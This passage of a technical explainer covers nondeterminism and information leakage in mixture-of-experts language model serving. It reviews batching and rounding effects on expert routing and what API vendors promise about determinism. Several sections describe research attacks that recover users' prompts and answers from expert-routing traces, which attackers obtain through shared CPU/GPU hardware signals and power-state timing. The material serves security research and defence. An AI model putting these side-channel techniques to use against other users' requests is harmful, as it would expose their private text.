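Queues can cause much longer delays. Chang and colleagues also tested an embedding service, which turns text into vectors for searching. A short query took 5.6 milliseconds when the service was otherwise idle and 200 milliseconds when it waited behind a heavy load of long documents.

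These figures aren't directly comparable with those for repetitive prompts. Chang and colleagues measured the time per token once an answer had started, and compared a shared server with an empty one. Huang and colleagues measured the wait before the answer, and compared two full batches of the same size. Their attack therefore slows the server without adding tokens, whereas an attacker who used very long prompts to get the same result would have to pay for the extra tokens. A delay of 38% from one harmless neighbour suggests that a user couldn't tell from a slow answer that someone was attacking the server.

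### Turning expert choices back into text

To read a prompt from its routing, an attacker has to obtain the routing trace, a record of which experts processed the tokens, and then decode it into text. The attacker doesn't have to influence the routing, as they would to recover a prompt through dropped tokens. Researchers have decoded varied, realistic text from traces they recorded on their own copy of the model. Obtaining a trace from someone else's running model is harder, and they have done it only on single test machines where the attacker could also run programs.

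In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp studied the decoding step with gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers. Each layer has 32 experts and sends each token to four of them. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits of information, and the choices across all 24 layers can carry up to 363 bits. The model uses some combinations more often than others, and the researchers estimated the actual total at no more than 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

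Researchers ran 100 million tokens of web text through a mixture-of-experts model in 32-token passages and recorded the experts chosen for each token. They then trained a second network to predict the text from these records. On new passages from the same collection, it predicted 91.2% of tokens correctly, making about three mistakes per passage. A simpler network that looked at each token's experts separately got 63.1%. Much of the improvement must therefore come from using the rest of the passage to resolve ambiguous tokens.

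The test gave the decoder several advantages:

- It had the trace from all 24 layers, with no errors.
- It had trained on traces from the same model.
- The training and test passages came from the same collection of web text.

The second advantage is easy to get for an open model, because anyone can run it and record pairs of texts and traces. For a closed model, an attacker would have to send in known texts and observe their traces through the same leak. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another, or how accurate it is with only some of the layers. When they added errors to the traces by replacing some of the experts at random, the decoder recovered less text but still recovered some.

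Some people could get the trace without an attack. If volunteers or different companies each run part of a model, the owner of one machine can see the expert choices made there. But that machine also handles the tokens' vectors, which contain more information than the choices. The result matters more for operators who keep routing logs and assume they are harmless. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting such logs as carefully as the text itself.

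### Watching the experts through shared hardware

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) carried out both steps. Their attacker runs a program on the same machine as the model. The program can't read the model's memory directly, so it looks for traces that the experts leave in shared hardware. On a CPU, these include how long each expert occupies the caches and which experts' data the model has recently used. On a GPU, a performance-monitoring tool shows how many threads each expert needs, and differences in memory access times show which experts were active.

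The attacker learns less about the prompt than about the answer. During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so the attacker sees only how many tokens each expert processed. These counts can reveal facts about the prompt but aren't enough to reconstruct it. During decoding, the attacker can see which experts processed each new token and try to reconstruct the answer word for word.

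The main tests used DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, on a workstation with a 12-core AMD processor and one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. When the prompts were short health records that followed known templates, the attacker had 99.8% accuracy in identifying which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. With freely worded prompts of similar length, accuracy was 56.5%, even when the researchers recorded the routing directly instead of inferring it from the hardware. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

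For answers, the attack recovered 92.8% of the tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU, compared with 93.6% from direct recordings. The GPU method identified 94.3% of the active experts. The model uses 156 experts per token across its 26 mixture-of-experts layers, so this is about nine mistakes per token. The decoder evidently works with an imperfect trace, but it needs suitable training text. When Ding and colleagues trained it on medical answers and tested it on general ones, accuracy with direct recordings fell from 93.6% to 67.8%.

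Models with fewer experts leaked less information. The attacker identified the illness in short, freely worded prompts only 9.5% of the time on TinyMixtral, which has four experts per layer.

Other programs on the machine also made the trace less reliable. With three other copies of the model running, the share of experts identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. Ding and colleagues don't report how much text the attacker could recover under those conditions.

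### Telling experts apart by their running time

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari et al., 2025) uses a different hardware signal. Recent Intel server processors have a unit for multiplying matrices, which powers down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 after a long idle period. A program on the same processor core can therefore time its own multiplication to find out how recently the model used the unit. If one expert takes longer than another, this timing can reveal which of them ran.

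The researchers tested this on a small two-expert model of their own, trained on 784 English sentences. One expert had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The attack identified the right expert every time when the difference was at least eight layers, 82% of the time when it was four, and 46% of the time when it was two, which is no better than chance.

Mixtral's experts are all the same size, unlike the experts in this design, which Kalyanapu and colleagues say mirrors Mixtral. The attack would probably have trouble telling Mixtral's experts apart, since it did poorly when experts differed by two layers. It also identified only which of two experts was chosen and didn't reconstruct any text. The result is good evidence that the power-saving feature leaks information, but weak evidence that an attacker could get a useful routing trace from a large model.

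Intel confirmed the hardware finding, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious forms of the attack. Keeping the unit awake all the time would remove the timing difference, but it increased power consumption by up to 12% in the researchers' tests.

### Why a commercial server is harder to read

An ordinary customer of a commercial service can send requests but can't run programs on the machine that processes them. Ding and colleagues also consider an attacker who rents part of the same physical server, but they tested only on their own workstation. Their setup most resembles an open model running on a computer that also has malicious software.

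The serving software is different too. The attacked version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs its experts one after another, which makes it easier to tell when each one starts and stops. According to Huang and colleagues, vLLM and similar servers instead run all the experts on a GPU in one combined operation.

Batching is probably an even bigger obstacle. Suppose 32 users share a decode step on a model like DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which routes each token to six of 64 experts. If routing is uniform and independent across tokens, about 61 of the 64 experts will be active in each layer. Real tokens share experts more often, but a list of active experts would still reveal very little about any one user. An attacker who could count the tokens at each expert would learn more, but those counts would cover the whole batch. Even after subtracting the counts for their own requests, whose routing they might know,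 they would have to separate the victim's tokens from everyone else's.

Ding and colleagues' tests with competing programs don't cover this case, because those programs were separate copies of the model, not other requests in the same batch. They leave the study of models spread over several GPUs to future work. They suggest that spreading the experts out could reduce the leaks they found, but that communication between the GPUs might create new ones.

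## How rounding differences change the choice of expert

Dropless serving stops requests from taking each other's places at an expert, but the batch can still affect routing. A router's scores come from long sums, and the server may add the terms in a different order when the batch changes. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which expert processes a token if two experts have almost the same score.

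### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a language model's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. When a computer adds a very small number to a very large one, it loses the digits that don't fit. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example in the programming language Python:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

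Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. Python keeps about 16 significant digits, and 1e20 + 0.1 would need 22, so the 0.1 is lost in the first line. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before Python adds the 0.1.

The lab also took four numbers between 1e−10 and 1, together with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all within 1e−16 of zero.

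Language models usually work with far fewer digits. Many use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 (0.0078125) apart. A GPU typically keeps the running total of a long sum at higher precision and rounds it to bfloat16 at the end. Most small differences between two totals disappear in this rounding. But if two totals in this range fall on opposite sides of the halfway point between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, the difference grows to a full 1/128.

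### Why the batch changes the order

A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs on many cores at once. The kernels that matter here add up many numbers to carry out matrix multiplication, attention, and RMSNorm, which rescales each token's vector according to the average size of its entries.

RMSNorm is the simplest case. The natural arrangement gives each token to one core, which adds up that token's numbers in a fixed order. If there are more tokens than cores, each core processes several tokens in turn, but the order within each sum stays the same. If there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores, as in the two-processor example in the first section.

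Matrix multiplication works in a similar way, except that each core computes a rectangular tile of the output. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers divides into 64 tiles of 128 by 128. These occupy only 64 cores, but a large GPU has more than 100. The software can use the other cores by splitting the sums inside each tile. Decode steps produce even smaller outputs because each request contributes only one token, so splitting is most useful when the server has few requests. The SGLang team gives the same explanation in its post for LMSYS.

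In the lab's comparison of a single row with the full matrix, the two results differed by as much as 1,669.25. That gap is less extreme than it looks because each result was the sum of 4,096 products, each of which could be as large as a million.

According to the lab, most matrix libraries give a request the same result at any position in the batch, provided the batch size stays the same. One exception is stream-k, a method that splits the sums differently for different tiles, so swapping the positions of two requests could change both results.

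In mixture-of-experts layers, the text of other requests in the batch can also affect rounding. Suppose 32 requests share a decode step on Qwen3-30B, which sends each token to eight of 128 experts. That makes 256 assignments, or two per expert on average, but one expert might get five tokens and another only one, depending on the text of the requests. These counts can affect rounding if the software chooses a calculation method for each expert based on how many tokens it has. If the software runs all the experts in one combined operation and chooses the method from the total number of tokens, only the batch size matters.

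*IsoMoE* (2026), a proposal for splitting large models between a CPU and a GPU, notes that the rounding of intermediate results also depends on the hardware. On such a system, an expert's output can depend on which processor holds its weights.

### The case against blaming concurrency

Many people used to blame the variation on parallel hardware. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he did too, until the lab's post changed his mind.

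The post also explains why a forward pass doesn't need atomic adds, the operations in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. There are often enough tokens for each core to compute complete sums by itself. When there aren't, the software can split a sum of 100 numbers into, say, five blocks of 20 and then add the five subtotals in a fixed order. This barely slows the computation. The one common exception in language models occurs during training, when the software works backwards through the attention layers.

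In the lab's Feynman test, batch-invariant kernels cut the number of distinct completions from 80 to one. That result alone doesn't rule out the older explanation, random timing, because the replacement kernels would also have removed any atomic adds. The stronger evidence against it is that an ordinary matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. If random timing were the cause, some of those results should have differed.

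The lab's explanation doesn't rely on anything specific to GPUs, so it should also apply to servers that use CPUs or TPUs. It also means that someone may get the same answer every time when testing a model on an otherwise idle machine, but several different answers from the same model on a busy service.

The Feynman test used a mixture-of-experts model, but counting completions can't show what caused the split at the 103rd token. The scores for "Queens" and "New York" may have been so close that rounding alone reversed their order. Or rounding may have sent a token to a different expert in an earlier layer, which may have changed the scores by much more.

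### How close two experts have to be

A router's decision is vulnerable only near its cut-off. The router margin is the gap between the score of the last expert chosen and that of the first one left out:

margin = s₍ₖ₎ − s₍ₖ₊₁₎

where s₍ₖ₎ is the kth-highest score and k is the number of experts per token. If rounding changes each score by at most ε, the two experts can swap places only if the margin is 2ε or less, because the most that can happen is that one score falls by ε and the other rises by ε. In the four-expert example from the first section, the second expert's score was 1.0 and the third's was 0.5. Ordinary rounding differences would have no chance of closing that gap.

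Suppose two experts are competing for the last place. One has a score of 2.0, and the other scores 1.995 in one batch and 1.997 in another. Bfloat16 has no numbers between 1.9921875 and 2.0, so 1.995 rounds down to 1.9921875 and 1.997 rounds up to 2.0. In the first batch, the expert with the score of 2.0 is chosen. In the second, the two experts tie, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. Yona and colleagues found, when they built their tie-breaking attack, that one version of PyTorch could return equal values from a short list in a scrambled order.

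Many models avoid such ties by computing router scores at higher precision. In *Switch Transformers*, for example, Fedus and colleagues used 32-bit numbers inside the router and bfloat16 in most of the rest of the model. In 32-bit precision, 1.995 and 1.997 both stay below 2.0, so the router doesn't choose the rival expert in either batch.

Computing the router's scores more precisely doesn't remove the problem, because the router's input has already been through earlier layers that round their results to bfloat16. Suppose one entry of a token's vector is 1.9921875 in one batch and 2.0 in another, and the router multiplies that entry by 0.5 to score a certain expert. The expert's score is then 0.0039 higher in the second batch, which is enough to put it ahead of another expert that led it by 0.002 in the first. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and many of them may change slightly,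 with effects that partly cancel out.

Models with more experts should have more close calls, because more scores fall in the same range. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With eight experts and two chosen, as in Mixtral, the average margin would be 0.38. With 128 experts and eight chosen, as in Qwen3-30B, it would be 0.06, and about 6% of tokens would have a margin below 0.0039 at any given router. Qwen3-30B has 48 layers, each with its own router, so nearly every token would have a margin that small in at least one layer. Real scores aren't independent or normally distributed, but the calculation shows that close calls needn't be rare.

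### What a different expert does to the output

In a dense model, a tiny change to a layer's input normally causes a tiny change to its output. When a router swaps expert a for expert b with almost the same score, the layer's output changes by about

g(e_b(z) − e_a(z))

where g is the weight that either expert would have received. The size of the rounding difference doesn't appear in this expression. A difference of one millionth can trigger the swap, and the swap then has the same effect as if the scores had changed by much more.

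The size of that effect depends partly on how many experts the model uses for each token. The last expert chosen has the lowest weight, and the weights add up to one, so it can supply at most half of the mixture in Mixtral and at most an eighth in Qwen3-30B. ZAYA1-8B, described by Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, sends each token to only one of 16 experts, so a swap replaces everything that the experts contribute in that layer. But Washbourne and colleagues report that their router makes more confident choices than the usual kind, which may make swaps less frequent.

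The effect of a swap also depends on how different the two experts are, and Abbasi and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about this. If Abbasi and colleagues are right that experts' outputs are almost unrelated, a swap usually replaces one part of the mixture with something quite different.

As with a dropped token, the change then spreads to deeper layers and to later tokens in the same request. The routers there receive vectors that have changed by much more than a rounding difference, so one swap can lead to others.

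### How often two engines choose different experts

The best measurements of routing changes come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. Developers usually generate the answers with serving software and update the model with separate training software. Both load the same weights, so they would assign the same probability to every token if arithmetic were exact. In practice, the probabilities differ, and training can fail if they differ too much.

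Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how much the choice of experts in Qwen3-30B differs between inference and training software. They used the inference software SGLang to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, about 20 million tokens in all, and recorded the experts chosen for every token. They then ran the same text through the training software Megatron and compared the choices.

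The two engines chose different experts in about 10% of router decisions. They differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six layers per token on average. If each of the 48 routers had disagreed independently 10% of the time, more than 99% of tokens would have been affected. That the actual share was only 94% suggests that disagreements cluster on certain tokens, as they would if a different choice of expert in one layer often caused more differences in later layers.

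To see how much this changed the model's predictions, Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two engines gave to each generated token. If r is the training engine's probability divided by the serving engine's, their measure is the average of

r − 1 − ln r

over all the tokens. This is zero when the engines agree and 0.31 when the training engine's probability is twice the serving engine's. The average was 0.00154 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. These are small numbers. If one token in 200 had a probability twice as high in the training engine and all the others matched exactly, the average would also be 0.0015. So although the engines disagreed about experts for nearly every token, most of those disagreements can't have made much difference to the next-token probabilities.

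For a few tokens, the two engines' probabilities differed greatly. One was more than twice the other about ten times as often in the sparse model as in the dense one.

The researchers then made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had chosen, while still computing their weights itself. The measure fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and large discrepancies became about ten times rarer. This is strong evidence that differences in routing, rather than some other feature of sparse models, caused most of the extra disagreement. The dense model is only a rough comparison because it also differs in size, but the sparse model's improvement doesn't depend on that comparison.

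Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern. They measured the difference between the two engines in log-odds:

ε = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

where p and q are the probabilities that the training engine and the serving engine give to the same token. (This ε is separate from the rounding limit in the section on router margins.) With ε = 1, a token at 50% in the training engine is at 27% in the serving engine, and a token at 99% is at 97.3%.

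In the dense model, ε stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding to bfloat16. In the mixture-of-experts model, most values were also close to zero, but a few were far larger, and these became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers. In one sparse model that had been through reinforcement learning, the average of e^ε was about 7 and the average of its square was 9.2 million, which is possible only if a few of the differences are enormous.

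Yu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the size of ε and the model's confidence (a rank correlation of −0.028). Confidence still gives some protection under greedy decoding. If a token has a 99% probability and there is only one alternative, ε must be about 4.6 to put the alternative ahead. Ordinary rounding differences are far smaller than that, but the rare, very large differences in sparse models might be enough.

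Both studies compare two engines rather than two batches. The engines use different kernels, and SGLang generates text token by token in a changing batch, while Megatron processes complete texts. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in batch size, but neither study separates this effect from the other causes.

Changing the software can have a large effect on the output even in a model with no experts. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran 256 mathematics prompts through the dense model Qwen3-8B with two attention libraries, FlashAttention and FlashInfer. The generated text differed for 52% to 55% of the prompts, compared with only 0.86% when the prompts were rerun with the same library. The 10% figure for router decisions therefore probably overstates the effect of changing the batch on a single engine.

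### Token changes when the batch changes

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) directly measured the effect of batching on dense models. In *MarginGate*, a proposal for rechecking only the risky steps of an answer, they compared the output of batched requests with that of a batch-invariant reference. They tested five models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. They counted only the steps up to the first difference, because the two texts could drift apart after it.

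The chosen token differed at 0.32% to 1.27% of these steps. For Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH500 problems, the rate was 0.48%. At that rate, if every step had the same independent risk, a 200-token answer would have about a 38% chance of matching the reference throughout, and a 1,000-token answer less than 1%. In real text, the risky steps probably cluster, so some long answers will match the reference and some short ones won't.

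These rates are higher than the 0.19% that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found when they compared individual and batched runs of a smaller model. Part of the reason may be that Chu and colleagues used different kernels for the reference, so even a request that ran alone on the ordinary kernels might not have matched it exactly. Their figures may therefore include some differences that other requests didn't cause.

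Most changes happened where the top tokens had nearly equal scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of tokens within half a point of the top score, including the top token, was 1.12 at steps where the output stayed the same and 2.24 at steps where it changed. In four of the five models, the reference token was always among the batched run's top three.

The exception was a reasoning model, a version of Qwen-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. In about 10% of its changes, the reference token ranked below 50th in the batched run. A tiny rounding difference shouldn't move a token that far, so those cases probably had another cause.

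Small errors didn't seem to build up during an answer. Chu and colleagues tracked the keys and values, which the server stores for each token so that later tokens can attend to it. Before the first changed token, these differed from the reference by a small, steady amount. At the first change, the difference in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B jumped to more than 40 times its earlier level. So in these models, a long answer is at risk because it contains many steps, rather than because errors accumulate.

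A rounding difference can make answers diverge quickly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that this divergence is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

These findings may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models. In a dense model, the near-tie that lets rounding change a token is visible in the vocabulary scores for that token. In a sparse model, the near-tie may occur at a router many layers earlier, and swapping experts there could change the output even if the top token seemed to have a comfortable lead. So the differences that Chu and colleagues found to be steady before the first changed token might occasionally jump in a sparse model.

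### Repeated batches in dense and sparse models

Verma compared dense and sparse models by changing the batch around a single prompt. He used greedy decoding in the vLLM server and ran the prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of itself, and among 128 mixed prompts. He then counted the distinct completions in each set of five.

| Model | Type | Distinct completions in the original sweep | Distinct completions in five repeated sweeps |
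|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | Not reported | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B | Mixture of experts | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | Not reported | 3.8 on average (3 to 4) |

In the original sweep, Qwen3-30B produced twice as many completions as Qwen3-8B, and its first visible change came at token 13 instead of token 58. The counts fell when Verma repeated the test, and Qwen3-30B did no worse than the dense Qwen3-14B in those sweeps. Only gpt-oss-20b stands out from the dense models, but it belongs to a different family, so its mixture-of-experts design may not be the reason. Verma claims only that the sparse models were at least as sensitive as the dense ones.

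In the original sweep of Qwen3-8B, the batch of 8 changed the answer but the batches of 32 and 128 didn't, so a larger batch evidently doesn't always disturb the output more. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty similarly found that certain batch sizes left their model's scores unchanged.

It's also odd that the counts changed when Verma repeated the sweeps, because a run-to-run deterministic server should produce the same completions each time it receives the same batches. One possible explanation is continuous batching. Even if 32 requests are sent together, the server may not process all 32 together at every step, so the batches may have differed between sweeps. Another possible explanation is that part of the software wasn't deterministic.

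One prompt isn't enough to estimate how often batching changes an answer. A prompt that leads to a near-tie early on could give several completions on almost any model, while one with an obvious answer might always give the same one. A fairer comparison of dense and sparse models would use hundreds of prompts and train both models on the same data.

### The missing test of expert choices

Verma didn't record which experts the models used, so his results can't show whether a change of batch altered the routing. In separate tests, he found that small changes to a model's weights could make its router choose different experts. This supports the idea that routers are sensitive, but those tests changed the weights rather than the batch.

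Batching very likely changes the choice of expert sometimes, because it changes the numbers that reach the router, and comparisons between engines show that small numerical differences can change the choice. But nobody seems to have published a study that logs expert choices while changing only the batch, and how often this happens on an ordinary server is unknown.

The experiment wouldn't be difficult to run with an open-weight model. A researcher could use a fixed text, so that the input tokens stayed the same even if the model's most likely next token changed. They would run the text twice alone, to check for run-to-run variation, and then in batches of different sizes, recording the chosen experts and the router margin at every layer. They would also vary the neighbouring text while keeping the batch size the same, to test whether the content of other requests matters or only their number.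 The researcher could then repeat the batched runs using the experts chosen in the solo run, as Ma and colleagues did with their two engines, to measure how much of the change in output came from routing and how much from rounding elsewhere.

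## What is known about nondeterminism in commercial APIs

Anyone running an open-weight model can fix the batch, change it and record which experts the router chooses, but customers of a closed model can only send requests and compare the replies. The best-known attempt to find the cause of nondeterminism without such access concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

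A user of Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had derived from GPT-3, raised the same complaint on the company's forum in 2021, before GPT-4 was released. A reply in the thread, *A question on determinism*, attributed the problem to floating-point arithmetic on GPUs. This arithmetic introduces tiny differences in the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities), which occasionally change the model's choice when the top two tokens nearly tie. GPT-3 was a dense model, so competition for places at an expert can't explain what Codex users saw.

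Two years later, a developer asked OpenAI staff about the varying outputs at a round-table meeting, and they replied that it puzzled them too. They suspected a bug or some nondeterminism in optimised floating-point calculations, according to 机器之心's *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, a Chinese article about the debate.

### Sherman Chann's argument

In August 2023, the developer Sherman Chann offered a different explanation in a blog post, "Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE" (mixture of experts). He took the idea from a short remark in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, a Google DeepMind paper about image models.

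The remark concerns sparse models that limit how many tokens each expert can take. If such a model fills those places with tokens from several inputs at once, the same batch always gives the same result, but the result for one input can change with the rest of the batch. The model can therefore have run-to-run determinism without batch invariance. The DeepMind researchers did not test this. They mentioned avoiding the problem as an advantage of their own design, Soft MoE, which gives each expert weighted averages of the tokens in a single input, so other inputs never enter the calculation.

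Chann argued that batching could explain nondeterminism in GPT-4. Reports at the time described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model, although OpenAI had not published its architecture. If the model limited how many tokens each expert could process and OpenAI batched different customers' requests together, one customer's answer would depend on other customers' requests, even though nothing in the system was random.

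He also counted the distinct completions that several OpenAI models produced. Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), a summary of his post, reports that GPT-4, and possibly some GPT-3.5 models, varied substantially more than the rest. He concluded that the cause was batching in a sparse model rather than a bug or floating-point error, and speculated that GPT-3.5-turbo might also be sparse.

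### Why the counts don't settle it

Chann's explanation holds only if GPT-4 was sparse, its servers limited expert capacity while answering users, and tokens from different customers' requests competed in the same groups. His counts of distinct completions are weak evidence, and mainly for the first condition. Besides possibly using experts, GPT-4 was newer than OpenAI's older models and may have run on different hardware and software, with a different number of requests per batch. The number of distinct completions also depends on how often the leading candidates for the next token are nearly tied as a model writes a particular answer.

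Rounding that varies with the batch can produce the same pattern on its own, as later experiments confirmed. In Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test, which used a sparse model, batch-invariant kernels removed all the variation. Those kernels don't stop tokens from competing for places, so competition can't have caused the variation in that test.

Chann may have been right that sparsity makes the variation worse but wrong about why. Rounding can also change which experts a router chooses, so GPT-4 could have varied more than a dense model even if every token had reached its chosen experts.

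Competition between requests for expert capacity may cause nondeterminism in GPT-4, but the nondeterminism could also occur without it. This explanation was a reasonable guess in 2023, when the best-known papers on large sparse models all described capacity limits. Nothing published since has confirmed it, and it was a mistake to rule out floating-point error as a cause.

### Measurements that could separate the two causes

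The two explanations do make some different predictions, but most of the useful tests require control of the server.

| Test | Prediction if rounding is the cause | Prediction if competition is the cause | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how far log-probabilities move between identical requests | Very small changes in a dense model, with occasional large ones in a sparse model | Larger changes when an important token loses an expert | Users, if the service returns log-probabilities |
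| Compare busy and quiet hours | Variation may change | Variation may change | Users, but they can't see the load |
| Repeat exactly the same batch | No variation | No variation | Operator |
| Keep the batch's size and shape but change the other requests' text | No change in a dense model, possible changes in a sparse one | Frequent changes | Operator |
| Give every expert room for the whole batch | Variation continues | Variation stops | Operator |

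The last test is the most direct. An operator could also log how many tokens the experts drop. If the answer still varied when the operator repeated the whole batch, neither explanation would be sufficient, and the operator would need to look for another cause, such as a difference between machines.

Log-probabilities are the best evidence available to an outside user. The user can request a single output token, so that differences in earlier tokens can't affect the comparison, and repeat the request hundreds of times. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, their log-probabilities differ by about 0.04, and a change in their order is almost no evidence about the cause. If the probabilities are 88% and 12%, the gap is about 2, and ordinary rounding in a dense model would be very unlikely to reverse the order.

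A large change would therefore be good evidence that the cause isn't simple rounding in a dense model. It wouldn't show that tokens were competing, because rounding can also change which experts are chosen, and that can change the probabilities a lot. Yu and colleagues found such rare, very large differences when they compared two engines running the same sparse model.

Server load is even less informative, because a quiet server doesn't necessarily give steadier results under either explanation. Small batches can lead kernels to split sums, and they also make chance imbalances between experts larger. The time of day is a poor guide to batch size, since the operator may start or stop machines as demand changes.

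A user could try to influence the batch by sending many other requests alongside a test request. Prompts that each repeat one token concentrate their tokens in a few experts. If many such prompts changed the test request's log-probabilities more than the same number of ordinary prompts of equal length, competition for those experts would become a more plausible explanation. But the user couldn't tell which requests shared a batch, and batch-aware routing or rounding that depends on the number of tokens at each expert might produce the same result. The test could also slow the service for everyone else.

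Outsiders have measured variation in commercial APIs but have not established its cause. AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that the model's token probabilities vary even with an unchanged prompt, a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. In the forum thread *Seed param and reproducible output do not work*, a user reports that log-probabilities differ on almost every identical call and that some tokens change rank. The variation therefore arises before the software picks a token, so a faulty random-number generator can't be the whole explanation. Rounding and competition between tokens for expert capacity both act before that point, so either could contribute.

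In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran eight tasks ten times each on five models behind commercial-style interfaces. They used settings that should have made the output deterministic, but none of the models gave consistent outputs across the tasks. In the published version, *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), they speculate that packing several jobs into one input buffer could be a source of the variation, but repeated outputs alone couldn't have tested this.

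### What OpenAI promises

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting, which fixes the random draws used to choose tokens. It also began returning a system fingerprint with each response. This code identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings behind the response, so a developer can notice when OpenAI has changed something. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023), which OpenAI has since archived, explains both features.

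Neither a fixed seed nor an unchanged fingerprint guarantees the same batch. A fingerprint can stay the same for months while the other requests on the server change at every step. OpenAI warned that responses could occasionally differ even when the seed, request settings and fingerprint all matched. It attributed this to the "inherent non-determinism" of its models without explaining what causes it.

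OpenAI's own demonstration shows that a fixed seed and a temperature of zero do not guarantee identical outputs. The company asked GPT-3.5-turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a seed of 123 and a temperature of zero. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but they contained four different texts. One first differed from the others at the third word, where it had "Rover" instead of "rover". Another ended its last sentence at "space travel", while two others continued for several more words. These look like choices between nearly equal options, which a very small disturbance could reverse.

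OpenAI concluded that the seed made the results much more consistent, but its comparison doesn't establish this because the temperature also changed. The earlier five responses had no seed and a temperature of 0.7. Lowering the temperature to zero should have removed the random draws even without a seed.

In its *Advanced usage* guide, OpenAI still describes its Chat Completions interface as non-deterministic by default, but says developers can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by fixing the seed and every other setting. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match, and that allowing longer responses generally makes them less deterministic. This fits both explanations, because a longer response has more steps at which a near-tie between tokens can be resolved differently.

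OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed parameter. Users in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in Chat Completions and left it out of the newer Responses interface. OpenAI says in its reference page *Create chat completion* that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

### What Google, Anthropic and Cohere promise

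Google Cloud tells developers that a temperature of zero always selects the most probable token and makes responses "mostly deterministic", though they can still vary slightly. It describes fixing the seed as a best-effort way to repeat a response, without a guarantee. In 2026, an example in *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, the Japanese edition of its parameter guide, still set the temperature to 0 and the seed to 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Content generation parameters* explains that developers can also request log-probabilities, which makes the best outside test possible on some Google models.

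Anthropic warns in its *Glossary* that identical inputs can produce different outputs at a temperature of zero, both on its own service and through other cloud providers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes this warning and adds, as though Anthropic had said so, that the differences are due to variations in GPU batching. That explanation may be correct, but the glossary doesn't give a cause.

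Cohere, a smaller provider, makes the stronger promise that repeating a request with the same seed will produce the same tokens, although model updates may invalidate the seed. Keeping that promise on a busy server would take batch-invariant calculations or some other way to control the batch, and Cohere doesn't explain in its guide how it does this.

Developers can no longer run the temperature-zero test on some of the newest models. Anthropic's API returns an error if a developer changes the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, or either of the settings that limit sampling to the most likely tokens. Real Python, a site for programmers, reports that the temperature restriction also applies to Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

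Random sampling makes batch dependence much harder to see from outside. Suppose other users' requests shift a token's probability to 60% in half of all batches and 40% in the other half. A user who makes one call per batch and sees only the sampled token will get that token half the time, as if its probability were always 50%. More calls wouldn't reveal the shift unless the user could group calls that the server had processed under similar conditions.

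### The fault that Anthropic traced to batch size

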